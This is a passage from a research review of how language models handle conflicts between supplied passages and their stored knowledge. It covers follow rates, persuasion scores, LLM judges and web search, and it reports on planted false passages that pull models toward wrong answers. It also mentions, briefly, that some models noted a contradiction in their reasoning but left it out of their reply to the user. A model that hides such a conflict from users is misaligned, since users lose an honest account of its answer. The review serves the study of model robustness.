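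The follow rates include questions that the models answered wrongly without a passage, where following the passage doesn't mean setting aside correct knowledge. In the reminder condition, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. None of the other four models showed a significant difference.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) controlled for differences in knowledge by using only questions that all five of its models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. The models then received a passage arguing for a wrong option. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the right answer most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The question set was small (150 before filtering), but the result supports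 the view that models with the same facts in their weights can differ in how readily they abandon those facts when a document contradicts them.

### The effect of an earlier answer

Jeripity Venkata compares the reminder with the earlier reply and concludes that a model defends an answer more when the answer appears in the conversation as the model's own words. GPT-5.5's follow rate fell from 98.2% with the reminder to 84.0% with the earlier reply, and DeepSeek's fell from 80.2% to 53.4%, while Llama's hardly changed. However, the earlier-reply prompt also announces that a new source disagrees, and the reminder doesn't. A model might resist because the prompt has pointed out a conflict, whether or not the model has given an answer before.

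In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London ran a cleaner test. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had invented so that they could set both. In one version Gemma's first answer stayed visible, and in the other they replaced it with "xx". After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 85.0% of the time when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also biased toward keeping a visible first answer.

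Simple copying doesn't explain this result. In another test, the researchers asked an easy question, which of two numbers is even, and sometimes displayed a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed that wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its actual answer.

Whether the bias is harmful depends on how the model treats advice without it. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability $c$ of being right, and the opposing adviser is right with probability $a$. With two options, Bayes' rule gives the first answer a new probability of

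$$\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a},$$

which falls below one half exactly when $c < a$. Advice that is right 70% of the time should therefore change the answer only if the model's confidence was below 0.70. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 0.96. Even advice no better than a coin toss usually changed its answer at any confidence below 0.77. When Gemma could see its first answer, its final confidence was closer to the Bayesian figure, a little too high instead of far too low. Its attachment to its own answer partly corrected its oversensitivity to contradiction.

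Whether a model accepts a statement can depend on who the statement is attributed to, as well as on its content. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented models with a moral judgement they hadn't favoured. GPT-4o adopted the judgement 90% of the time when the prompt described it as the model's own past view, and 29% of the time when the prompt described it as a third party's suggestion. The gap was much smaller in newer models, so the effect of attributing a view to the model itself may not carry over from one generation to the next.

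An earlier answer can even affect replies to other questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) entered "Yes" or "No" as a model's reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked something else about chess. Changing that one word shifted the next answer in all 22 open-weight models tested. Answers to several questions asked in one conversation are therefore not independent.

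### Telling the model which source to use

Nothing else in Jeripity Venkata's study changed the answers as much as the instruction. With the same sentence in view, GPT-5.5 followed it 100% of the time when told to use only the document and 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Because these percentages leave out answers that matched neither source, they hide a good deal. The rates for the three popularity groups make it possible to work out the number of answers of each kind under the own-knowledge instruction, out of 100:

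| Model | Passage's answer | Stored answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

In the earlier-reply condition, Gemini dropped its own answer almost every time. With the own-knowledge instruction, it gave the planted answer only six times, which shows that it can answer from stored knowledge when a passage contradicts it. Gemini follows the passage by default, but the user can prevent this with a one-sentence instruction. Ignoring the passage didn't always bring back the stored answer, though, and about half of Gemini's responses matched neither the stored answer nor the planted one.

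In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested more kinds of instruction on a larger set of 3,629 questions about dated news events. They paired each question with a true passage, a false one and one without the answer. They also asked the questions closed-book to find out what each model already knew. The table shows how often each model switched to the false answer on questions about older events that it had answered correctly without a passage.

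| Model | Use both sources | Check the passage, then rely on it | Beware of misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |

The prompt in the first column instructed the model to give whichever answer it believed. The middle prompt instructed it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy and to abstain if not, but also to treat the passage as the primary basis for its decision. Every model adopted more false answers under the middle prompt, even though that prompt sounds more careful. For example, under the first prompt, o4-mini correctly answered that Joe Biden had nominated Xavier Becerra as health secretary, despite a passage naming Julián Castro. Under the middle prompt, it answered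 "Castro".

The same prompt also made models reject good evidence. Across all the older events, GPT-5.1's accuracy with *true* passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. With the warning prompt in the last column, an instruction to trust its own knowledge over the passage, the model adopted false answers less often, and its accuracy on true passages changed by less than one percentage point.

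The instruction to rely on the passage, rather than the request to check it, seems to have led the models to adopt false answers. On 902 recent events, Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told the models to rely on the passage without asking them to check it, and all five adopted about 97% of the false answers. Adding the check lowered that rate for every model, by 2 to 18 percentage points. However, the prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment can't show which one caused the effect. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of its grades in a balanced sample, but no people checked them.

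A warning helps less when the model has no answer of its own. On the recent events, where closed-book accuracy was 10% or lower, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers after the warning.

### How far the family differences go

Whether a model's weights are public is a poor guide to how it treats a supplied passage. Jeripity Venkata argues that closed models are better than open-weight ones at following an instruction to ignore a document. The gap in the data is wide, but it depends on only two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. Lai and Huang tested both alongside a small closed model, GPT-4.1 Mini. On facts it knew, GPT-4.1 Mini adopted false answers more often than either of them under all three prompts. Luo and colleagues also found that a closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored close to the open-weight ones.

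Part of the gap may also come from missing knowledge. DeepSeek V3 answered only 39.6% of the PopQA questions correctly without a passage, and a model can't easily follow an instruction to use its own answer if it doesn't have one. In *FutureBench*, after the warning, DeepSeek V3 adopted the false answer on 29.8% of the questions it could already answer and 68.6% of those it couldn't. Missing knowledge can't explain the whole gap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only slightly more questions correctly without a passage than DeepSeek V3 did, yet hardly ever gave the planted answer.

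The study tested only one model per company, so it can't separate the behavior of a family from that of a single release. The models also differed in age. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in 2026, and the Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models were older. Luo and colleagues tested later models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek but an earlier one from OpenAI. Comparing the two studies suggests that some family differences hold across releases better than others. Gemini deferred more than GPT and Claude in both. DeepSeek V3 followed the passage least of the five models after committing to an answer, but in Luo's test, where models hadn't first committed to an answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro deferred more than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.

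The work also has a single author, and its passages are bare sentences with no source, date or argument. Its reference list attributes the paper by Xie and colleagues to Augenstein, so its account of earlier experiments needs checking against the originals. These weaknesses are unlikely to overturn the main contrasts, which are very large, but differences of a few points, such as that between GPT-5.5 and Claude, mean little.

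These follow rates don't measure whether the model told the user about the contradiction. In Luo's multiple-choice test, only about a third of the responses mentioned it, and models that did were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the contradiction in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models tasks that used the false documents, such as updating an emergency department's protocol. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error more often than the others, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. Both correcting the error and refusing the task could protect a user.

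### When the task decides which source is right

The instructions in these experiments stand in for a difference between real tasks. A summary of a contract should keep to its terms, but checking a draft for factual errors requires stored knowledge. *Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze of Johns Hopkins University, built five tasks around this point and gave the same contradictions to each:

- *Copying*: extract the sentence in the passage that answers the question.
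- *Document only*: answer from the passage and nothing else.
- *Own knowledge*: ignore the passage.
- *Both sources*: combine the passage with stored knowledge, and give both answers if they differ.
- *Two passages*: answer from two passages that contradict each other, again giving both answers.

The questions came from collections in which real sources support different answers. One question asks about the most common occupation in Kodimunai, an Indian village. One passage mentions fishing, and another lists fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. To find out which answer a model had stored, the researchers asked it in several wordings whether each answer was correct. They kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then used the passage for the rejected answer as a plausible contradiction and had GPT-4o write an implausible one.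 The models chose from four options in every task except the copying task.

The table shows how often each model picked its stored answer when told to ignore the passage.

| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
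| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |

GPT-5.2 lost 55 points when given plausible passages that it was supposed to disregard, whereas GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer on only 5 of 100 questions under a similar instruction. Both the models and the test material may contribute to this difference. Jeripity Venkata's random substitutions resemble the implausible passages, which GPT-5.2 resisted much better, and its prompt also warned that the document might contain errors. Many questions in *Task Matters* have two defensible answers, so a model had some reason to accept the other one. The low follow rates for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini therefore probably understate how often these models would follow a well-written document that contains a believable mistake.

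Adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right helped models on the document-only task but hurt them on the own-knowledge task. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the first and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the second. Repeating the original passage to the same length improved document-only answers about as much and hurt own-knowledge answers less. Contradictions made little difference to copying.

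The models were worst at reporting a disagreement. When the task called for both answers and the contradiction was plausible, none of the five open-weight models chose exactly the right pair more than 2.1% of the time. The main scores for this task are much higher, up to about 60%, because they give partial credit for choosing one of the two answers.

The document-only results are less reliable than the own-knowledge results, which have the same direction in the main experiment and in an appendix that varies the instruction's wording. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B's document-only score was 65.3% when the passage agreed with it and 28.5% when the passage plausibly disagreed. In the appendix, the scores were 44.8% and 57.5%, which reverses the order. Firmer wording, such as "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", didn't remove the problem. It raised Mistral-7B's own-knowledge score on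 plausible contradictions from 15.3% to 23.1%, but made OLMo2-7B worse on average.

### Models as judges

Grading is also a document-only task, because a judge model should grade a response against the reference answer even when that answer contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze had two people grade 50 responses and compared their grades with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.90 between the two people and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people.

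In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The response agreed but repeated dangerous advice from its passage, including treating the tooth with motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect. This broke the grading rule, though most people would sympathise with the decision. *Task Matters* suggests that stronger models may be even worse judges, because GPT-5.2 lost so much accuracy on the own-knowledge task.

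A larger test gives that suggestion little support. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped the reference answers in four question sets for wrong ones and had 13 models grade responses that matched either the original or the swapped reference. The table shows grading accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps. A model that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

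| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting responses that matched the swapped reference. When Lee and colleagues swapped in an answer that agreed with the judge's stored knowledge, accuracy barely fell, so the judges could do the task and made errors only when the reference contradicted that knowledge. Accuracy fell less with plausible swaps (GPT-4o scored 77.1% on SciQ) than with random ones, which fits the finding that models are less likely to follow absurd passages than believable ones.

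Larger models weren't reliably better judges. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step didn't solve the problem either. But the thinking version of Qwen3-30B did far better than the ordinary one, and GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. The risk is therefore greatest in evaluations that still use older or non-reasoning judges, especially where the reference answer has changed since the judge's training ended.

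## Measuring the pull of a passage in probabilities

A follow rate counts only the answers that models give. Suppose a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Poland, and a passage naming London lowers this to 0.55. "Warsaw" is still the most likely answer, so the follow rate shows no effect, even though the passage has brought the model close to changing its answer. Another passage might lower "Warsaw" only from 0.51 to 0.49, but count as a success because "London" is now more likely. Researchers who can read the model's probabilities can tell these cases apart.

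In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B 500 questions about official languages, each after a false statement, such as that Brazil's official language is French. Some statements made the false answer much more probable without making it the most probable answer.

They also asked models to rate a film from 0 to 9 after ten invented reviews, nine positive and one negative, and varied the position of the negative review. In all four sizes of Qwen2.5 they tested, the negative review shifted the probabilities more when it came first or last than when it was in the middle, though the ratings themselves showed no such pattern.

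### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues proposed two scores. The *persuasion score* measures how far one passage $c$ changes the probabilities of all the possible answers $a$ to a question $q$:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\, \ln \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

One measure of a passage's pull is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answer probabilities with the passage and those without it. It is zero if the passage doesn't change the probabilities and grows as they differ more. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

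Suppose there are two possible answers, and a passage moves their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7. The persuasion score is

$$0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx -0.294 + 0.877 \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}.$$

A weaker passage that moved them only to 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.16 nats without changing the top answer, so a positive score doesn't imply a changed answer. Inferring a positive score from a changed answer is safer. *ProvenAI* (2026) proves that if a model gives at least 90% probability to each word it writes with a document in the prompt, and removing the document changes the answer, the divergence at the first word where the two answers differ is at least 0.32 nats.

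The *susceptibility score* describes the question instead of the passage. It is the average persuasion score over many passages, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q).$$

If half of the passages scored 0.58 and the other half changed nothing, the susceptibility score would be 0.29 nats. A low score means the answer stays much the same whatever the prompt contains.

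In the strict definition, the baseline $p(a \mid q)$ is an average over all the passages, not the model's answer with no passage. The susceptibility score then equals the *mutual information* between passage and answer, which is how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the answer. With this baseline, the example gives 0.13 nats instead of 0.29. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same baseline and similar passages.

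### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Du and colleagues expected models to be less susceptible on subjects they knew from training. For each of 122 topics, such as capitals or official languages, they took 50 real names (e.g. the singer Adele) from a database and had GPT-4 invent 50 more (e.g. "Udo König"). They wrote 600 short statements per topic and measured the effects on six Pythia models.

In the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, familiar names had significantly lower susceptibility scores than invented ones for 73 of the 122 topics with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million weights, showed none. Because Pythia's training text is public, the researchers could also count how often each name appeared near its answer. This count correlated only weakly with susceptibility (−0.23). Name-answer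 pairs that were very common in the text rarely had high scores, but rare pairs had both high and low ones.

These results agree with the follow-rate experiments in which famous facts were harder to override. They also cover questions that a follow rate measures poorly, such as those about Udo König, for which a model has no stored answer but its probabilities can still change.

The persuasion score was less successful at predicting the final answer. If it measures persuasion, statements whose answer the model adopted should score higher than statements that left its answer unchanged. They scored significantly higher for 59% of topics with open questions but only 34% with yes-or-no questions. This may be because the original answer to every yes-or-no question was "yes", so a statement could raise the score by making the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

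### Size and direction

The persuasion score measures the size of a shift but not its direction. If two answers each start at a probability of 0.5, a passage scores 0.37 nats whether it moves them to 0.9 and 0.1 or to 0.1 and 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues therefore proposed a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how much closer the passage brings the model to a chosen answer. In its simplest form, it is the target's probability with the passage minus its probability without the passage. In the earlier example, the second answer rose from 0.2 to 0.7, so its targeted score is 0.5. Other forms give partial credit for answers close to the target, so a film rating of 8 counts as closer to a target of 9 than a rating of 3 does.

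Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, measured the size and direction of the pull in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They added correct or incorrect claims to multiple-choice questions and attributed each claim to a user or a document. On a set of common-sense questions, incorrect claims lowered confidence in the right answer by an average of 7.3 bits, equivalent to dividing its probability by about 160. Correct claims raised it by only about 2 bits.

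An answer that starts at a probability of 0.5 can gain at most one bit, because probabilities stop at 1, but it can lose any number of bits as its probability approaches zero. A larger shift in bits for false claims therefore doesn't mean that they had more influence on the models than true ones. Bits work well for comparing false claims with each other but are poorly suited to comparing them with true claims.

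### How far an ideal reader would move

Whether a persuasion score of 0.58 nats is good or bad depends on how far the passage *should* have moved the answer. As with the advice given to Gemma, Bayes' rule provides a standard if the reader knows how often passages are right.

Suppose that memory gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.15 over nine other answers. A passage says B. Passages are right with probability $r$, and a wrong passage names any one of the ten false answers equally often. If B is true, the passage says B with probability $r$. If A is true, the passage says B only if it is wrong and happens to pick B out of ten, which has probability $(1-r)/10$. After reading it, the odds of A to B are

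$$0.8 \times \frac{1-r}{10} \;:\; 0.05 \times r.$$

| Share of passages that are right | Odds of A to B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Persuasion score of the ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.008 to 0.045 | 15% | 83% | 2.0 nats |
| 50% | 0.04 to 0.025 | 55% | 34% | 0.4 nats |

The ideal reader switches to B in the first case and keeps A in the second, although the memory and the passage are the same in both cases. It switches when about 62% of passages are right.

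How passages go wrong also matters. If B is a popular misconception and every wrong passage repeats it, the odds at 90% reliability become 0.08 to 0.045, and the reader should keep A. By the same reasoning, an exact copy of a passage adds no evidence. Models do react to copies, but *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that the probabilities eventually levelled off as a claim was repeated.

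Most conflict tests never tell the model how reliable their passages are, so there is no agreed right answer to compare the model's answer with. The proportion of false passages in the test then determines which behaviour scores well. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, ran several methods on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents in their version contained an altered answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, a method that ignored the document and often abstained beat the system they designed by about 20 points. On the unaltered documents, that method scored 54 points lower than their system.

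They prove the general point with a simple formula. Let $S(1)$ be a method's score when every passage is right and $S(0)$ its score when every passage is wrong. If the method takes no account of reliability, its score when a share $\pi$ of the passages is right is

$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi) S(0).$$

This is a straight line, so a method that does well only with right passages does steadily worse as the share of wrong ones rises. A reader who knows $\pi$ can change strategy as $\pi$ changes, and never does worse than the best of these lines. The proof assumes that settings differ only in their share of right passages, not in what the right or wrong passages look like.

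A few tests give the model a figure for a source's accuracy. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), some prompts state that independent checks found a source accurate 95% or 55% of the time. Without such a statement, a model can only use indirect cues, such as where a claim comes from. Li, Chu and colleagues found that a claim attributed to a document had more influence than one attributed to a user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The difference nearly disappeared when the claims included details specific to the question.

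### Facts that change over time

A model may also be unsure of a fact because its training text contained several answers. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a passage more or less persuasive. They compared static, changing and disputable facts. They identified changing facts by counting edits to the relevant Wikidata entry, and disputable ones by looking for words that editors of controversial Wikipedia articles had changed back and forth.

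They replaced the score of Du and colleagues because it uses only the first token of an answer, which may be an uninformative word such as "The". They drew ten answers to each question with and without the passage, and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Budapest" and "It is Budapest" count as one. Their *coherent persuasion score* is the average KL divergence between the groups obtained with the passage and those obtained without it. The score is flawed because it compares every group with every other, so it is above zero when a model's answers fall into several groups, even if the passage changes nothing.

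The same grouping gives *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much the model's answers vary in meaning. If the answers to a prompt $x$ form $V$ groups $g_1, \ldots, g_V$, the estimate is

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{V} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \ln p(g_v \mid x).$$

The researchers tested chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 with about 7 billion weights each, so the results describe small models from 2023 and 2024. For cases where the passage's answer differed from the model's earlier answer, the table shows how often the model switched to the passage's answer and how often it repeated its own.

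| Kind of fact | Llama 2: switched | Llama 2: repeated | Mistral: switched | Mistral: repeated | Qwen2: switched | Qwen2: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4% | 6.2% | 70.5% | 5.4% | 61.5% | 6.9% |
| Changing | 61.0% | 9.4% | 51.6% | 7.0% | 44.8% | 7.5% |
| Disputable | 63.8% | 9.4% | 62.5% | 6.5% | 59.5% | 7.4% |

All three models switched most often on static facts. For Llama 2, the number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with the coherent persuasion score, so passages about frequently edited facts tended to move the model less. Popularity had a weaker, positive correlation (0.10). Semantic entropy had almost none (0.003), so the model was no easier to persuade when its answers varied a lot.

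Marjanović and colleagues interpret these results as resistance caused by conflicting training data. The evidence for this is limited. Models switched answers 17 to 19 points less often on changing facts than on static ones, but they repeated their earlier answer only 0.6 to 3.2 points more often. Most of the difference therefore came from responses that did neither. Without a passage, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and changing questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to keep. Half of the passages were also unaltered, so many switches were ordinary corrections.

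Before reading the passage, the model also assigned its answer a lower probability for changing and disputable facts than for static ones. A passage can then raise that probability further, whether or not the training data conflicted. Popularity, edits and semantic entropy together explained only about 14% of the variation in persuasion. Jeripity Venkata found no effect of edits in five newer models, which is another reason for caution.

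### Reading conflict from entropy

The scores so far compare two sets of probabilities. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, instead measure whether the passage makes the model more or less certain. They use entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when many tokens are equally likely. Their *Confidence Gain* is the entropy of the next token without the passage minus its entropy with it:

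$$CG = H\bigl(p(x \mid \text{question})\bigr) - H\bigl(p(x \mid \text{passage and question})\bigr).$$

A positive value means the passage made the model more certain, and a negative value suggests a conflict. The CK-PLUG method uses negative values to decide which tokens to adjust.

The measure was tested on four open models, which were given questions from Natural Questions with either a supporting passage or one altered to contain a false answer. One altered passage named Montreal as the capital of the Habsburg Empire. Supporting passages lowered the entropy at the answer, and false ones raised it. In two of the four comparisons, false passages had less effect.

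Confidence Gain detects uncertainty, so it can miss a conflict when a passage changes the model's answer and leaves it more certain. When a passage moves the probabilities of two answers from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7, entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.88 bits, and the gain of −0.16 correctly signals a conflict. But if the passage moves them to 0.02 and 0.98, entropy falls to 0.14 bits and the gain is +0.58, even though the probabilities have shifted further towards the new answer. A false passage that makes the model nearly certain of a new answer is therefore scored as a supporting one. This is a serious weakness in a conflict detector because models often adopt fluent false passages.

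The threshold published in the appendix also has a problem. Bi and colleagues flag a token only if its Confidence Gain is below −1, −2 or −3 times the entropy with the passage, depending on the model. Entropy is never negative, so the gain can't fall below −1 times that entropy, and the printed rule would never flag anything. Their software presumably applies a different rule, since the method does change the models' answers.

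Even a reliable conflict detector wouldn't show which source is right. Pham and Tran tested this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that gives the same value in both directions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B false information and measured the divergence at the first word of its answer. The average was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't, a difference well within the margin of error.

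### What the measures require

All of these measures require token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models often withhold or provide only for the most likely tokens. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models, many of them small and old. Partial access also distorts the results. For one model, Pham and Tran could get probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens and had to treat the rest as a single group, which can only understate the divergence.

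Researchers can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this takes a lot of computation and is imprecise. With ten samples, an answer whose true probability is 0.5 will often appear four or six times. Reasoning models are also harder to measure because they may have largely settled on an answer by the time they have written out their thoughts, so probabilities measured at that point could miss an earlier pull from the passage.

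Many studies save effort by looking only at the first token of the answer. This fails when the competing answers begin with the same token, as "New York" and "New Zealand" might, or when the model starts with something other than an answer. In Pham and Tran's tests, the first token began an answer in only 52% to 59% of cases, even though the prompt ended with "Answer:".

The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Du and colleagues found that persuasion and susceptibility scores barely changed between two wordings of a yes-or-no question but differed considerably between two wordings of an open question. "What is the capital of Slovenia?" calls for a name, while "The capital of Slovenia is" could continue with "a" or "located". With the second wording, some of the probability that a passage shifts is unrelated to which city the model would name.

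## Real documents and live web search

The passages that researchers write to contradict a model usually make one clear claim and appear right next to the question. Real pages can be long, outdated or about a slightly different subject, and a model that does its own searching may never open the page with the answer. Researchers use tests with real documents to check which laboratory findings hold under these conditions.

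### Real contradictions and missing answers

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) chose questions that open models of the time answered wrongly from memory, then gave the models real documents containing the right answer. The models corrected themselves more often than experiments with planted passages had suggested. They were more likely to keep a wrong answer if the document also mentioned it, as real documents often do. For example, a report of the 2026 World Cup final names both Spain and Argentina, so a model whose stored answer is Argentina will find that name in the text too.

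A year later, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2025) compared planted passages with web pages retrieved for claims that fact-checkers had investigated. Their paper, *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports that artificial test sets exaggerate features that are rare in real pages, which makes models look more responsive to context than they are. No single feature of a real passage's text predicted its influence well, and features related to its source predicted it better. Kortukov's documents always contained the right answer, while many of Hagström's were unreliable, incomplete or hard to follow, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

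Many retrieved pages don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Google, labels a passage as sufficient if it has enough information for a definite answer to the question. The label doesn't depend on a reference answer, so a language model can apply it to any question and passage. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well when the passage was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. GPT-4o abstained far more readily in the EchoQA experiments, perhaps because "unknown" was one of the listed options.

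### How much of a long answer comes from the document

Most of these tests ask for a name or a number. In a longer answer, a model can mix sentences from the document with sentences from memory, and a follow rate can't describe the mixture. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, split each answer into minimal factual statements and used a separate model to check whether the supplied text supported each one. If $n$ is the number of statements and $C$ is the supplied text, the contextual-knowledge score is

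$$CK = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[S_i \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a supported statement and 0 for any other. The remaining statements count as parametric knowledge. That label is generous, because a statement the model inferred from the document may end up in this group along with facts it recalled.

The documents were Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish and Danish, cut to at most 50 statements. The prompt was "With this information, tell me about" followed by the topic's name. In English, most models' scores levelled off at 70 to 75, while those of the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-235B, reached only about 55. The prompt didn't tell the models to use only the supplied text, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that a model failed at grounding.

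Tao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models score lower because their longer, step-by-step answers depart from the document, but they didn't test this. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model used less of the document. If two answers contain the same 20 statements from the document, but one adds 8 statements that aren't in it and the other adds 16, their scores are 71 and 56.

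Reasoning step by step doesn't always lower the score. When the researchers asked Llama 3.2 90B, an ordinary chat model, to reason this way, its answers covered less of the document, but a larger share of their statements came from the document. The study included only two reasoning models, so the gap could also come from some other difference in how their developers trained them.

Tao and colleagues also swapped the names of people and places in 20 articles to make the text false. The table shows the scores with the original and altered text.

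| Model | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.3 | 52.9 |
| o3 | 49.6 | 46.3 |

The models used the false text a little less than the true text but still took much of their answers from it, which is consistent with the high follow rates for fluent planted passages. The reasoning models used less of the text whether it was true or false, so their low scores don't show that they were better at spotting errors.

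The paper's title refers to another finding, that every model drew most on the first quarter of the document and least on the last. This pattern hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the statements for 450 questions, which suggests that it doesn't arise because Wikipedia articles tend to put the most important facts first. So even in a text of 50 short statements, a correction near the end is less likely to affect the answer than a claim at the start. Instructing Llama 3.2 90B to use only the supplied text and to draw evenly on all of it reduced the imbalance.

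### Searches that mislead

When a model searches the web, the documents in its prompt depend on what the search returns. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for *SealQA* for which an ordinary Google search returns poor results. Each question is labelled either "conflicting", if the results mix right and misleading answers, or "unhelpful", if none of them has the right answer. Each question took over an hour to write, and many require the reader to tell apart two similar people or events.

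The researchers tested some models with ChatGPT's built-in search, in which the model writes its own queries. For the others, a program ran the search and pasted the results into the prompt.

| Model | Search method | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Built-in | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | Built-in | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Built-in | 13.8 | 11.8 |
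| DeepSeek-R1 | Pasted | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| o3-mini | Pasted | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pasted | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Pasted | 4.3 | 11.4 |

Without search results, DeepSeek-R1 answered more questions correctly than any model here except GPT-5, but its accuracy fell by half when it received them. The loss came from questions about older facts. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, while on questions whose answers change within a year it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. The search results evidently led the model to give wrong answers to many questions it could have answered correctly from memory. Planted passages produce the same kind of error, but here the misleading text came from the web.

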